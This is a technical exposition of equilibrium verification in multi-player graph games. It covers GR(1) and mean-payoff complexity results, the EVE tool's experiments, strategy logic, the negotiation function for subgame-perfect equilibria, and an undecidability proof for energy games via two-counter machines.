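Most practical goals need only a small part of LTL. Gutierrez and colleagues study a fragment called GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1. Its formulas have the form

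(GFψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GFψₘ) → (GFθ₁ ∧ … ∧ GFθₙ),

where the ψs and θs are combinations of basic facts without temporal operators. Such a formula is true if, whenever every assumption ψ recurs forever, every guarantee θ does too. The gossip goal has this form, without assumptions. F(corner) does not, but one can add a label that stays true once the robot has arrived and use GF(arrived) instead.

An algorithm can track a GR(1) goal with two counters, one for the next assumption to wait for and one for the next guarantee. This replaces the doubly exponential automaton with a table of (m + 1)(n + 1) entries, so computing punishment regions takes polynomial time. The algorithm still has to try every set of winners, but it can reuse the same memory for each. Gutierrez and colleagues also give the players mean-payoff goals while the designer's property remains a formula. The results are as follows:

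| Players' goals | Designer's property | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial for a fixed number of players | polynomial for a fixed number of players |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

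The problems in the PSPACE rows are hard because they include ordinary model checking. If every player's goal is always true, every path is an equilibrium outcome, and E-Nash becomes the problem of deciding whether some path satisfies the LTL property. GR(1) properties avoid this source of hardness.

For mean payoffs, the algorithm uses punishment values and linear programming, as in turn-based games. The GR(1) property adds one of two constraints to the linear program, requiring the play either to spend no time at states where a chosen ψ holds or to visit states where each θ holds. The problem therefore stays in NP, as it does without the property.

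The same method can check whether some equilibrium that satisfies the property gives the players a total payoff of at least, or at most, a given number. Gutierrez and colleagues add a player who never influences the game and whose reward is the sum of everyone else's, and they bound that player's payoff. This problem and the corresponding one for the worst-off player's payoff are both PSPACE-complete for LTL properties and NP-complete for GR(1) properties. Binary search over the possible totals then approximates the best and worst totals that equilibria can reach.

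Another way to reduce the complexity is to allow only memoryless strategies. Each one is a table with one action per state, so an algorithm can try them all in polynomial space. Model checking is then PSPACE-complete even for strategy logic, which can express Nash equilibrium. But the restriction changes the problem, because a player without memory cannot punish a deviation unless the current state shows that it happened. A game may therefore have Nash equilibria but none in memoryless strategies.

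All these results measure the input by the number of states, which can be misleading because engineers usually describe a system by its variables, and n Boolean variables can give 2ⁿ states. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* that, on such compact descriptions, the PSPACE-complete problem for strategy logic in the memoryless case becomes complete for AEXP(poly), a class that allows exponential time and polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all". A polynomial-time algorithm for GR(1) goals takes exponential time if it first has to write out all the states. For LTL goals, the equilibrium problems are 2EXPTIME-complete whether the input lists states or variables.

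### The EVE tool and its experiments

The Oxford group implemented its algorithm in EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. The user describes each component as a module that controls some Boolean variables, with rules for when it may change them, and gives each module an LTL goal. EVE expands the description into a graph, builds the automata, and passes the parity games to an existing solver. It answers all three questions and, when it finds an equilibrium, can also produce the strategies.

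*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* compares EVE with two other tools. PRALINE computes Nash equilibria in concurrent games with simpler goals than LTL, and MCMAS is a general model checker for multi-agent systems that supports strategy logic with memoryless strategies. The main test used the gossiping servers, on a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and a limit of two hours per run. These are the times for Non-Emptiness, in seconds:

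| Servers | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 760.65 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.63 | 255.02 | over 7,200 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697.49 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

EVE scales best, but going from six servers to eight can make it almost 300 times slower. EVE took 634 seconds to solve E-Nash with six servers and exceeded the time limit with seven. With four servers, EVE took 3.5 seconds, PRALINE 548 and MCMAS 3,258. This comparison favours EVE, because the other two tools do not support E-Nash directly and had to solve a larger game with two extra coin players. In a second case study, processes vote on who may access a shared data item. With eight processes, EVE answered all three questions in between 167 and 747 seconds, while the other two tools ran out of time.

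The case studies test speed and give little evidence of how useful the rationality assumption is. One property EVE checked for the servers was that, in every equilibrium, some server serves clients infinitely often. An ordinary model checker could have confirmed this, because servers that all gossip at once must all go back to serving at the next step. The rationality assumption matters for a different property, that every server gossips infinitely often. This fails on paths where a server keeps serving clients for ever, but it holds in every equilibrium because any server can switch to gossiping and so reach its goal.

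In another experiment the tools disagreed about whether an equilibrium exists, because they differ in what a strategy can depend on. In EVE, strategies can depend on the players' actions, whereas in PRALINE and MCMAS they depend only on the states. If two players' deviations lead to the same state, players who see only the states cannot tell whom to punish. Splitting that state into two copies that behave identically may therefore create an equilibrium. The original and split models are bisimilar, meaning that they match each other step by step, and they satisfy the same temporal-logic formulas. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) explains that EVE's method depends on strategies whose equilibria are the same in bisimilar models.

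In one of two bisimilar three-player games, EVE found an equilibrium, but PRALINE and MCMAS found none. On the version with 50 states, EVE took 656 seconds and PRALINE took 790. In the other game, all three tools found equilibria at first. When the model grew from 9 states to 12, MCMAS reported that there were none, because memoryless strategies were no longer enough.

The third test, an E-Nash problem, was whether the robots have an equilibrium that avoids collisions on square grids with randomly placed obstacles. A robot has to move at every step, so it can let the other pass only if it has two free squares to move between. EVE's average time rose from 1.6 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid to 22.5 on a 5 × 5 grid, but only to 32.3 on a 6 × 6 grid. The jump occurs because a coordinate with five possible values needs three bits instead of two. This lengthens the formula for "same square", and the automaton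 grows much faster than the formula. In all the experiments, building the parity game was the bottleneck, as the theory predicts.

Other tools solve related problems. EAGLE, a prototype by Wooldridge and colleagues, checks whether given strategies form an equilibrium when goals are in CTL, a logic of branching futures. The check takes at most exponential time. PRISM-games 3.0, which *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites, verifies games that involve chance and supports simultaneous moves and equilibria. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents an automata-based tool that decides what a coalition can enforce against everyone else but does not look for equilibria.

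### Strategy logic

EVE analyses only Nash equilibria. Strategy logic provides a uniform way to ask the same questions about other kinds of equilibrium. It extends LTL with variables for strategies. ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ means "there is a strategy x such that", x means "for every strategy x", and (i, x) means that player i follows x. If γᵢ is player i's goal, the strategies x₁, …, xₙ form a Nash equilibrium exactly when this formula is true:

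NE(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ) ⋀ᵢ ( ⟨⟨y⟩⟩(i, y)γᵢ → γᵢ ).

The part in brackets is true if player i already reaches their goal or has no strategy y that would reach it while the others keep their strategies. E-Nash for a property φ is then the problem of deciding whether some strategies x₁, …, xₙ satisfy both NE(x₁, …, xₙ) and (1, x₁) … (n, xₙ)φ.

Aminof, Malvone and colleagues (2016), in *Graded Strategy Logic*, express subgame-perfect equilibrium by adding one more layer:

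z₁ … zₙ (1, z₁) … (n, zₙ) G NE(x₁, …, xₙ).

Here the players first follow arbitrary strategies z₁, …, zₙ, and switching to x₁, …, xₙ at any moment along the resulting path must give a Nash equilibrium. The zs are arbitrary, so the path can pass through any history and the formula covers all subgames. To check whether some or all subgame-perfect equilibria satisfy φ, one replaces NE with this formula.

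The formula evaluates each goal from the current moment onwards. This makes no difference to goals such as GF gossip, but a robot whose goal is F(corner) would have to reach the corner again after arriving. Adding the label that stays true after arrival solves this problem too.

No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the complexity of model checking for strategy logic. The usual method builds an automaton that reads strategies as infinite trees, and each switch between "there is" and "for all" can make the automaton exponentially larger. With LTL goals, deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies φ needs only one switch, from "there are strategies x₁, …, xₙ" to "for all z₁, …, zₙ and all deviations". The problem is therefore in 2EXPTIME, as it is for Nash equilibria. The bound cannot be lower, because the game between a system with goal φ and an environment with goal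 ¬φ gives the same answer for both kinds of equilibrium. For quantitative reachability, by contrast, moving from Nash to subgame-perfect equilibria raises the complexity class from NP to PSPACE.

Aminof and colleagues also add counting to strategy logic, so that a formula can require at least g different equilibria. One can then decide in 2EXPTIME whether a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium or exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. If a game has a single equilibrium, E-Nash and A-Nash have the same answer, and it does not matter which equilibrium the agents would choose. But this test is stricter than a verifier needs, because it treats two strategies as different if they disagree after any history, even one that never occurs. A game whose equilibria all produce the same path may therefore fail it.

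## Subgame-perfect equilibria: the negotiation function

Strategy logic can express subgame-perfect equilibrium for temporal-logic goals but not for mean payoffs, and its tree-automata algorithms are slow even for parity goals. Punishment values gave much faster algorithms for Nash equilibria, but they do not carry over unchanged to subgame-perfect equilibria, because they are defined on the assumption that the punishing players will give up any payoff to hurt the deviator.

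In the three-vertex game with mean payoffs, the punishment value at a is 0 only because the owner of b may punish by moving to c, giving up a payoff of 1. If the owner of b must act rationally while punishing, the owner of a can secure 1 by moving to b, so the correct demand at a is 1.

In a larger game, the higher demand at a might make another player's threat empty, which would raise another demand, and so on. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) describes these repeated corrections with a single function, the negotiation function.

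### Requirements and the negotiation function

A requirement is a function λ that assigns to each vertex v a real number or ±∞. The value λ(v) is the lowest payoff that the owner of v will accept from a play through v. If payoffs are prefix-independent, a play π is λ-consistent when μⱼ(π) ≥ λ(v) for every player j and every vertex v of player j that π visits. The Nash outcomes of parity and mean-payoff games are the plays consistent with the punishment values.

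Suppose the token is on a vertex v of player i, and the other players want to keep i's payoff low. Their strategies σ₋ᵢ are λ-rational if there is a strategy σᵢ for player i such that, after every history that σ₋ᵢ allows, the play that results when everyone follows σ = (σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) is λ-consistent. The others expect player i to follow σᵢ. Player i may deviate from it repeatedly, but after each deviation the others need a new plan that everyone, including player i, would accept.

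The negotiation function turns a requirement λ into a new requirement nego(λ). For a vertex v of player i,

nego(λ)(v) = inf over λ-rational σ₋ᵢ of sup over σᵢ of μᵢ(⟨σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ⟩),

where plays start on v. This is the formula for the punishment value p(v), except that the punishers may use only λ-rational strategies. If they have none, nego(λ)(v) is +∞.

The function never lowers a demand. Player i can always do what the others expect, and the resulting play is λ-consistent, so it gives i at least λ(v). The function is also monotone, meaning that if λ ≤ λ′ at every vertex, then nego(λ) ≤ nego(λ′), because higher demands leave the punishers fewer plans to choose from. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, such a function has a least fixed point, a requirement λ* with nego(λ*) = λ* that is no higher than any other fixed point at any vertex.

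### The three-vertex game by hand

One can often find λ* by starting with no demands at all and applying the function until nothing changes. In the three-vertex game this takes two rounds, and a third confirms the result:

| Requirement | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₀ | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| λ₁ = nego(λ₀) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₂ = nego(λ₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| λ₃ = nego(λ₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under λ₀ no player demands anything, so every play is consistent and the punishers may use any strategy. The first round therefore gives exactly the punishment values, and the λ₁-consistent plays are the Nash outcomes, including the play that loops on *a* forever.

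In the second round, the owner of b demands a payoff of 1. Any λ₁-rational plan must keep the token on b once it gets there, since the owner of b gets 1 only that way. The owner of a can therefore get 1 by moving to b, so λ₂(a) rises to 1. The value at b stays at 1, the maximum payoff, and the value at c stays at 0 because the token cannot leave c.

The third round changes nothing, so λ₂ is the least fixed point. The λ₂-consistent plays from *a* loop there finitely many times and then stay on *b*, which agrees with the direct argument about subgame-perfect equilibria.

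Longer chains of threats take more rounds. In an example by Brice and colleagues, two players move among four vertices a, b, c and d and earn 1 only by looping on a. After the first round, the demand is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere. It rises to 1 at b in the second round, at c in the third and at d in the fourth. Each rise occurs because a neighbour no longer accepts 0, so the player can rely on that neighbour to pass the token on towards a.

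### Why the least fixed point gives the equilibria

If payoffs are prefix-independent and the infimum in the definition of nego is attained whenever λ-rational strategies exist, then a play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it is λ*-consistent. Brice shows that parity and mean payoffs meet both conditions.

To see that equilibrium outcomes are λ*-consistent, take a subgame-perfect equilibrium σ. For each vertex v, let λ(v) be the lowest payoff that σ gives the owner of v after any history ending on v. Every play that σ prescribes after any history is then λ-consistent, so after any history ending on v, the strategies of the players other than the owner of v are λ-rational.

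Because σ is an equilibrium in every subgame, the owner of v cannot gain by deviating from σ in any subgame that starts at v. In some of these subgames, σ gives the owner a payoff arbitrarily close to λ(v), so nego(λ)(v) ≤ λ(v). Since nego never lowers a demand, λ is a fixed point. It is at least as high as λ* everywhere, so the outcome of σ also meets the demands of λ*.

For the converse, take a λ*-consistent play π and let all players follow it. If player i leaves π at v, the others switch to a λ*-rational punishment that limits i's payoff to nego(λ*)(v) = λ*(v), and i gets at least this much by staying on π. So far the argument is the same as for Nash equilibria.

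Another player j might refuse to carry out the punishment. The punishers' plan is itself λ*-consistent, so it gives j at least λ*(w) at every vertex w where j could abandon it. If j abandons it at w, the remaining players, now including i, hold j to λ*(w). Player j therefore gains nothing by refusing, so the threat against i is credible.

The proof must also handle a punished player i who mistakenly moves to a part of the graph where i can secure less than before. The old punishment could then be too weak and leave i a profitable deviation in the new subgame, so the others start a harsher one suited to the new position. The level to which they hold i can only fall, and it takes finitely many values, so these restarts eventually stop.

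If λ* is +∞ at the initial vertex, no play is λ*-consistent, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. This happens in some mean-payoff games.

### Prover and Challenger

The definition of nego(λ)(v) ranges over infinitely many strategies, each with infinitely many histories. János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski, in work published in 2017, had already used a two-player game that gives the same number. Prover acts for the punishers and wants player i's payoff to be low. Challenger acts for player i and wants it to be high. Starting from v, they proceed as follows:

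1. Prover proposes a λ-consistent play from the current vertex. If there is none, Challenger gets +∞.
2. Challenger accepts the play, which ends the game, or chooses a vertex of player i on it and leaves it there by another edge.
3. After a deviation, Prover has to propose a new play from the vertex that the token has reached.

If Challenger accepts a proposal, the payoff is what player i gets from the whole play. If Challenger deviates infinitely often, the pieces between deviations join into one infinite play, and the payoff is what i gets from that play.

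In the three-vertex game, Prover and Challenger compute nego(λ₁)(a) as follows. Prover proposes to loop on a forever, which is allowed because λ₁(a) = 0. Challenger leaves for b. Prover cannot propose the play that continues to c, because it gives the owner of b only 0 and λ₁(b) = 1. The only legal proposal is to stay on b. Challenger accepts, and the payoff is 1. Under λ₀, the proposal to go to c would have been legal, and Challenger would have got 0.

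Flesch and Predtetchinski wanted to prove that equilibria exist. Their method is not an algorithm, because Prover may have uncountably many plays to propose and the iteration may need infinitely many rounds. When only finitely many payoffs are possible, the method characterises the equilibria exactly. Meunier (2016) used another Prover–Challenger game to decide directly whether a suitable subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. This game grows with the number of possible payoff combinations, so solving it takes a lot of computation when there are many players, and it cannot be used for mean payoffs.

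Brice and colleagues make the negotiation game finite by letting Prover propose one edge at a time. A position records the current vertex and the set M of vertices visited since Challenger last deviated. If Challenger eventually stops deviating, the rest of the play has to satisfy the owners of all the vertices in M. If it doesn't, Challenger gets +∞. A deviation resets M to the vertex where the token lands, since the players have dropped the earlier plan.

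The finite version, called the concrete negotiation game, can be used to compute nego, but the game is large. Prover can have up to 20 · 2²⁰ positions, about 21 million, on a graph with 20 vertices. The sharper complexity results return to whole plays and show that Prover needs only a few simple ones.

### Parity games: NP-complete

Ummels proved that every parity game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE). He also showed that the constrained existence problem for SPEs is NP-hard and solvable in exponential time. *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* (2021) proved that the problem is NP-complete.

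Membership in NP requires a short proof for every yes-answer. It consists of:

- a requirement λ with the value 0 or 1 at each vertex
- for each vertex v, a set of proposals with which Prover holds the owner of v to λ(v), one play for each vertex that the token may reach
- one further play, the outcome of the equilibrium.

The algorithm checks that the outcome is λ-consistent and has payoffs in the given intervals. It also checks that Prover's proposals hold the owner of each vertex v to a payoff of at most λ(v), which confirms that λ is a fixed point. λ does not have to be the least fixed point λ*, because λ* is no higher than λ at any vertex, so every λ-consistent play is also λ*-consistent.

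Prover needs only lassos, which are plays made of a finite path followed by a cycle repeated forever. What Challenger can achieve after a deviation depends on where it happens and on which vertices the token has visited since the previous deviation, because the colours of those vertices recur if Challenger deviates forever. Prover can therefore replace any play by a lasso that visits the same vertices infinitely often and reaches new vertices in the same order. In a graph with n vertices, the path needs at most n³ + n² steps and the cycle at most n².

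Prover can also propose the same lasso every time the token returns to a vertex. If two plays are interleaved, the smallest recurring colour of the result is the smallest recurring colour of one of them, so mixing two proposals that are bad for Prover never produces a good one.

Once the proposals against player i are fixed, only Challenger has choices left, on a graph with roughly n⁴ positions. The algorithm searches this graph for a proposal that player i wins, or for an infinite sequence of deviations whose smallest recurring colour is even. Either would refute the claim that the demand is 0.

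We can try this check on the three-vertex game. For both players, we give b colour 0 and the other vertices colour 1, so both win exactly when the token ends on b. If looping on a forever is a subgame-perfect outcome, then λ(a) must be 0, because the owner of a loses that play.

The claim must also give a value for b. If λ(b) = 0, Prover can propose moving to c, but Challenger, acting for the owner of b, wins by refusing every time and staying on b. If λ(b) = 1, Prover can hold the owner of b to the claimed demand but not the owner of a, because Challenger can move from a to b, where Prover can propose only to stay. The claim fails in both cases. The true fixed point, with 1 at a and b and 0 at c, passes.

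The formula game from the Nash case also proves NP-hardness here, because the equilibrium that corresponds to a satisfying assignment is subgame-perfect if the players of false literals plan to exit.

The universal threshold problem is coNP-complete because its complement is NP-complete. Brice and colleagues use the product game to conclude that subgame-perfect rational verification is also coNP-complete, for both programs and protocols. So for parity goals, excluding empty threats does not change the problem's complexity class.

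*On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games* shows that deciding whether a given λ is the least fixed point is complete for BH₂, a class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. Here the two questions are whether λ is a fixed point and whether no smaller one exists. The paper also shows that deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces a play that satisfies a given LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking alone.

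### Few players and few colours

For parity games, one can also compute λ* by plain iteration. Each round that changes anything raises the demand at some vertex, so the iteration takes at most about n rounds. Brice uses this to show that constrained existence is fixed-parameter tractable in the number p of players and the number m of colours, meaning that the running time is a fixed power of n multiplied by a factor that depends only on p and m.

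The saving comes from the set M in the concrete negotiation game. With payoffs of 0 and 1, a visited vertex either imposes no condition or requires its owner to win. Prover therefore only has to remember which players must win, and there are 2ᵖ sets of players instead of 2ⁿ sets of vertices. The resulting algorithm takes time 2^(2^O(pm)) · n¹².

The exponent of n does not grow with the number of players, unlike in the Nash algorithm that tries about nᵏ combinations for k players. But even without the constant hidden in the O, the other factor is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, for two players and three colours. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing where the difficulty lies than as a practical method.

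For Büchi goals, which require the token to visit a given set infinitely often, constrained existence for Nash equilibria is in polynomial time. Brice leaves open whether the same holds for subgame-perfect equilibria.

### Mean-payoff games: iteration may never end

With mean payoffs, iteration can approach the least fixed point without ever reaching it. In an example by Brice and colleagues, player 1 owns a vertex a and player 2 a vertex b, and the token can travel between the two. Going back and forth forever gives both players an average of 2. Each vertex also has an exit to a separate region, where an indifferent third player makes all the moves:

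- In the region beyond a, the third player can give players 1 and 2 the averages (0, 1), (2, 2) or any mixture of them.
- In the region beyond b, the third player can give them (1, 0), (2, 2) or any mixture of them.

Player 1 can secure 1 by always moving from a to b, even if all the other players work against it. The worst outcome is then that player 2 exits and the third player chooses (1, 0). By symmetry, player 2 can also secure 1, so the first round assigns a demand of 1 to both a and b.

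Suppose both demands have reached some number d between 1 and 2. Player 1 again always moves to b. If player 2 always sends the token back, player 1 gets 2. To hold player 1 to less, player 2 has to exit, and will do so only if its own average payoff is at least d. Let s be the share of (2, 2) in the mixture beyond b. Player 2 gets 2s, so s must be at least d/2. Player 1 gets 2s + (1 − s) = 1 + s, which is at least 1 + d/2.

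Each round thus replaces d by 1 + d/2. The demands are 1, 3/2, 7/4, 15/8, ..., and after n rounds they are 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The least fixed point is 2 at both vertices, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives both players 2, but the demands stay below 2 after any finite number of rounds.

We can instead solve the equation λ = nego(λ) directly. In the example, this means solving d = 1 + d/2, which gives d = 2. Brice and colleagues show that this works in every mean-payoff game because nego is piecewise affine, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities divide the space of requirements into pieces, and on each piece a linear formula gives nego(λ).

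The negotiation function is piecewise linear because Challenger has an optimal memoryless strategy in the concrete negotiation game, and there are finitely many such strategies. Against each one, Prover chooses a part of the graph to stay in and a mixture of the cycles there, and the players' demands impose linear inequalities on that mixture. Constructing all the pieces takes doubly exponential time. This showed that the constrained existence problem is decidable, with an upper bound of 2EXPTIME and a lower bound of NP.

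### A fixed point with a short description

*The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games* (2022) lowered the upper bound to NP by showing that constructing the pieces is unnecessary. A short proof can instead include a fixed point, provided its values do not have too many digits.

The fixed points form a finite union of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, and the least fixed point is a corner of one of them. There may be a huge number of sides, but a few are enough to determine a corner. Each side comes from averages over cycles in the concrete negotiation game. These cycles can be exponentially long, but the numerator and denominator of each average have only polynomially many digits. The corner's coordinates solve a few equations with coefficients of this size, so they also have polynomially many digits.

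We still need a short proof that the stated requirement is a fixed point, and the method for parity games does not work here. An example game has two vertices, a owned by player 1 and b owned by player 2. Each vertex has a loop, and edges run between them in both directions. The loop at a gives the players (0, 1), the loop at b gives (1, 0), and each edge between a and b gives (2, 2). If the plan is to visit a three times, then b three times, and repeat, player 1 receives 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 in each round of six steps. Player 2 receives the same total, so each player averages 1 per step.

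Player 1 can try to do better by moving to b early to collect the crossing payoff of 2 more often. Player 2 can respond by looping on b, which gives player 1 only 1 per step. A threat to loop there forever is not credible, because player 2 would average 0. A threat to loop for a fixed number of steps before returning to the plan is credible but too weak, because player 1 could average more than 1 by deviating after each return.

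Player 2 can solve this by looping for longer after each deviation, for instance for t² steps after a deviation at time t. If player 1 stops deviating, the plan resumes and the delay does not affect player 2's average. If player 1 never stops, the loops at b take up almost all the time and player 1's lower limit is 1. The requirement with value 1 at both vertices is therefore a fixed point, and the plan is a subgame-perfect outcome. But no finite-memory strategy can carry out the punishment.

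Brice handles all such punishments with one kind of pattern. From each vertex, Prover always proposes a play that follows a fixed path, repeats a fixed cycle and then continues in a fixed way. Only the number of repetitions changes, growing quadratically with time. If Challenger deviates infinitely often after such cycles, the worst cycle dominates the average. Each pattern has a short description even though the strategy needs infinite memory. To enforce the demand at one vertex, Prover needs only one pattern for each vertex that the token may reach.

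A short proof for a mean-payoff game therefore contains a requirement, a set of patterns to enforce the demand at each vertex, and a description of which vertices the outcome visits, which it visits infinitely often, and how it divides its time among cycles there. An algorithm can check all of this in polynomial time. A version of the formula game shows that constrained existence is also NP-hard, so it is NP-complete and the universal threshold problem is coNP-complete, as for Nash equilibria.

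For mean-payoff games with a fixed number of players, the Nash problem takes polynomial time using the two-player algorithm of Lu and colleagues. But for subgame-perfect equilibria in these games, Brice leaves open whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, and identifies the endless iteration and the size of the concrete game as obstacles to the approach that works for parity.

### Quantitative reachability: PSPACE-complete

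*The Complexity of Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Quantitative Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2019) proved that constrained existence is PSPACE-complete when players want to reach their targets as quickly as possible. An earlier proof had shown that the problem is decidable but gave no good bound on its complexity. The 2019 algorithm labels vertices and tightens the labels until they stop changing. Brice counts this work and that of Flesch and Predtetchinski as the two independent origins of the negotiation function, since each round of tightening corresponds to one application of it.

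Reachability payoffs depend on the beginning of the play, because a player who has reached a target has nothing left to gain or lose. Brihaye and colleagues therefore make a separate copy of each vertex for every set of players who have already reached a target. The label on a copy is the largest number of further steps that its owner will accept before reaching a target. The label is 0 if the owner has already reached one and starts at +∞ otherwise.

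To update a label, the algorithm finds, for each edge the owner could take, the longest wait the owner might face afterward among all plays that respect the current labels. The new label is one more than the shortest of these waits.

Suppose c is the target of both players in the three-vertex graph. In the first round, the label at b becomes 1, because its owner can move straight to c. The label at a stays at +∞, since the owner of b might loop on b forever. In the second round, plays from b must reach c in one step, so the owner of a can guarantee reaching c in two steps, and the label at a becomes 2. The labels then stop changing, and the only subgame-perfect outcome goes directly from a through b to c. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, may loop on a forever if the owner of b threatens to stay on b.

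The update considers only one changed move at a time, after which all players return to the plan. This is enough because a player who reaches a target does so after finitely many steps, so only finitely many moves of a successful deviation matter. These moves can be removed one at a time, starting with the last, until a single changed move makes the difference. Game theorists have used this property since Harold Kuhn's work in 1953.

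The property fails for mean payoffs. If the owner of b in the original three-vertex game plans to move to c at every opportunity, staying on b any finite number of times before returning to the plan still gives 0, while staying forever gives 1. Challenger must therefore be able to deviate infinitely often in the mean-payoff version of the negotiation game.

The plays that respect the final labels are the infinite paths of a larger graph. Each state of this graph consists of the current vertex, the set of players who have arrived, and the number of further steps each remaining player will accept. Brihaye and colleagues show that the graph has at most exponential size. An algorithm can search it for a path in polynomial memory by storing only the current state and guessing the next one.

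*Constrained existence problem for weak subgame perfect equilibria with omega-regular Boolean objectives* (2018) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard even when players care only about whether they reach their targets, not how soon. The proof translates quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every x there is a y that makes this formula true", into games. It depends on subgame perfection, whereas the paper's NP-hardness proof also applies to Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium needs only punishments after a deviation, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium also needs rational play after every move a player could have made, which lets the game express "for every x".

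The universal threshold problem for reachability games is also PSPACE-complete, so subgame-perfect verification is probably harder than Nash verification in these games, where the latter is coNP-complete. In parity and mean-payoff games, one demand per vertex is enough, and a short proof can list them all. In reachability games, the demand at a vertex also depends on which players have already reached their targets, so with p players a single vertex can have 2ᵖ different demands.

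## Energy payoffs: undecidability

In a reachability game, each vertex has only finitely many possible demands. With energy payoffs, what a player can demand depends on their running total, which can be any number. A game on a finite graph can therefore store unlimited information in these totals. Brice and colleagues show that the game can also compute with the totals, and that this makes rational verification undecidable.

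A player's energy is the running total of their rewards. A player whose energy drops below 0 loses, whatever rewards come later. Researchers had studied energy payoffs mostly in two-player zero-sum games, and Brice and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithmic results for games where several players each have their own goal.

### Two-counter machines

A two-counter machine is a very simple program. It has a finite list of states and two counters, each of which holds a natural number and starts at 0. Every state except the final one has exactly one instruction, of one of two kinds:

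- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given state.
- Test a counter. If it is positive, subtract 1 and go to one given state. If it is 0, leave it alone and go to another.

The machine has no input and makes no choices, so it has exactly one run. It halts if the run reaches the final state.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose an algorithm H could decide this for every program and input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P, uses H to find out whether P halts on its own text, then loops forever if P would halt and halts if P would not. If we run D on its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

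Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that the problem remains undecidable for two-counter machines, because two counters can simulate any memory. We can store a program's memory as two stacks of binary digits, one on each side of the place where the program is working. Each stack can be stored as a single number. Doubling the number and adding a digit puts that digit on the stack, and halving the number removes the last digit. With a third counter as scratch space, a machine can double and halve by repeated adding and subtracting.

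A single counter can then store three counter values x, y and z as the number 2ˣ3ʸ5ᶻ. Adding 1 to x means doubling this number, and x is 0 exactly when the number is odd. The second counter is scratch space for the multiplications and divisions. The machine needs no input because its first instructions can load any starting number.

### Five players who simulate a machine

Given a two-counter machine, Brice and colleagues construct an energy game with five players. Each counter i has two players, whom we call Keeper i and Auditor i, each with energy equal to the counter's value. The fifth player, Witness, owns no vertex and loses only if the machine reaches its final state. All rewards not listed in the table are 0.

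| Vertex | Who chooses | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ (start) | Keeper 1 | stay forever, or go to s₂ |
| s₂ | Keeper 2 | stay forever, or go to the machine's first state |
| state that adds 1 to counter i | no choice | go to the next state; Keeper i and Auditor i get +1 |
| state q that tests counter i | Keeper i | answer "positive": go to the state for a positive counter, and Keeper i and Auditor i get −1; or answer "zero": go to q′ |
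| q′ | Auditor i | accept: go to the state for a zero counter; or object: go to the exit, and Auditor i gets −1 |
| exit | no choice | stay forever |
| final state | no choice | stay forever; both Auditors and Witness get −1 on every turn |

The edges do not depend on anyone's energy, so the players' incentives, not the graph, have to force Keeper i to answer a test truthfully. Suppose that a Nash equilibrium makes Witness lose. Only the final vertex takes energy from Witness, so the play reaches it, and both Auditors lose as well. Before that, Keeper i could have given a false answer in two ways.

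If counter i is 0 and Keeper i answers "positive", Keeper i's energy drops below 0. Keeper i therefore loses but could have won by staying on sᵢ forever. This is a profitable deviation, so the play is not an equilibrium outcome.

If counter i was positive and Keeper i answered "zero", Auditor i had energy at least 1 at q′. Auditor i could have objected, lost 1 energy and stayed at the exit with energy at least 0. Since Auditor i loses on the final vertex, objecting is a profitable deviation.

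Each counter needs two players because a player fails an energy payoff condition only when its total is too low. Keeper i's payoff therefore rules out subtracting from an empty counter, but not reporting a nonempty counter as empty, which only leaves Keeper i with extra energy. Auditor i can use that energy, so it has a reason to stop the play.

In any Nash equilibrium where Witness loses, every answer is therefore true, and the play follows the machine's run to its end. So if such an equilibrium exists, the machine halts.

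Conversely, suppose that the machine halts. Let the Keepers always answer truthfully and the Auditors always accept. (The published proofs mistakenly have the Keeper answer "zero" when the energy is positive.) The play reaches the final vertex, where Witness and both Auditors lose. The Keepers win, so they have nothing to gain by deviating, and Witness cannot move. An Auditor can object only after a true answer of "zero", and objecting then needs energy that the Auditor does not have, so the Auditor would still lose. The profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which Witness loses.

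Witness therefore wins every Nash equilibrium exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm for the universal threshold problem with t = 0 would decide the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. The universal problem is not even RE, because a procedure that confirmed every yes-answer could also confirm that a machine runs forever whenever that is true, which is impossible.

Witness can also be Leader, with a program that never has to move. Nash rational verification is therefore undecidable even when the system does nothing and there are four other players.

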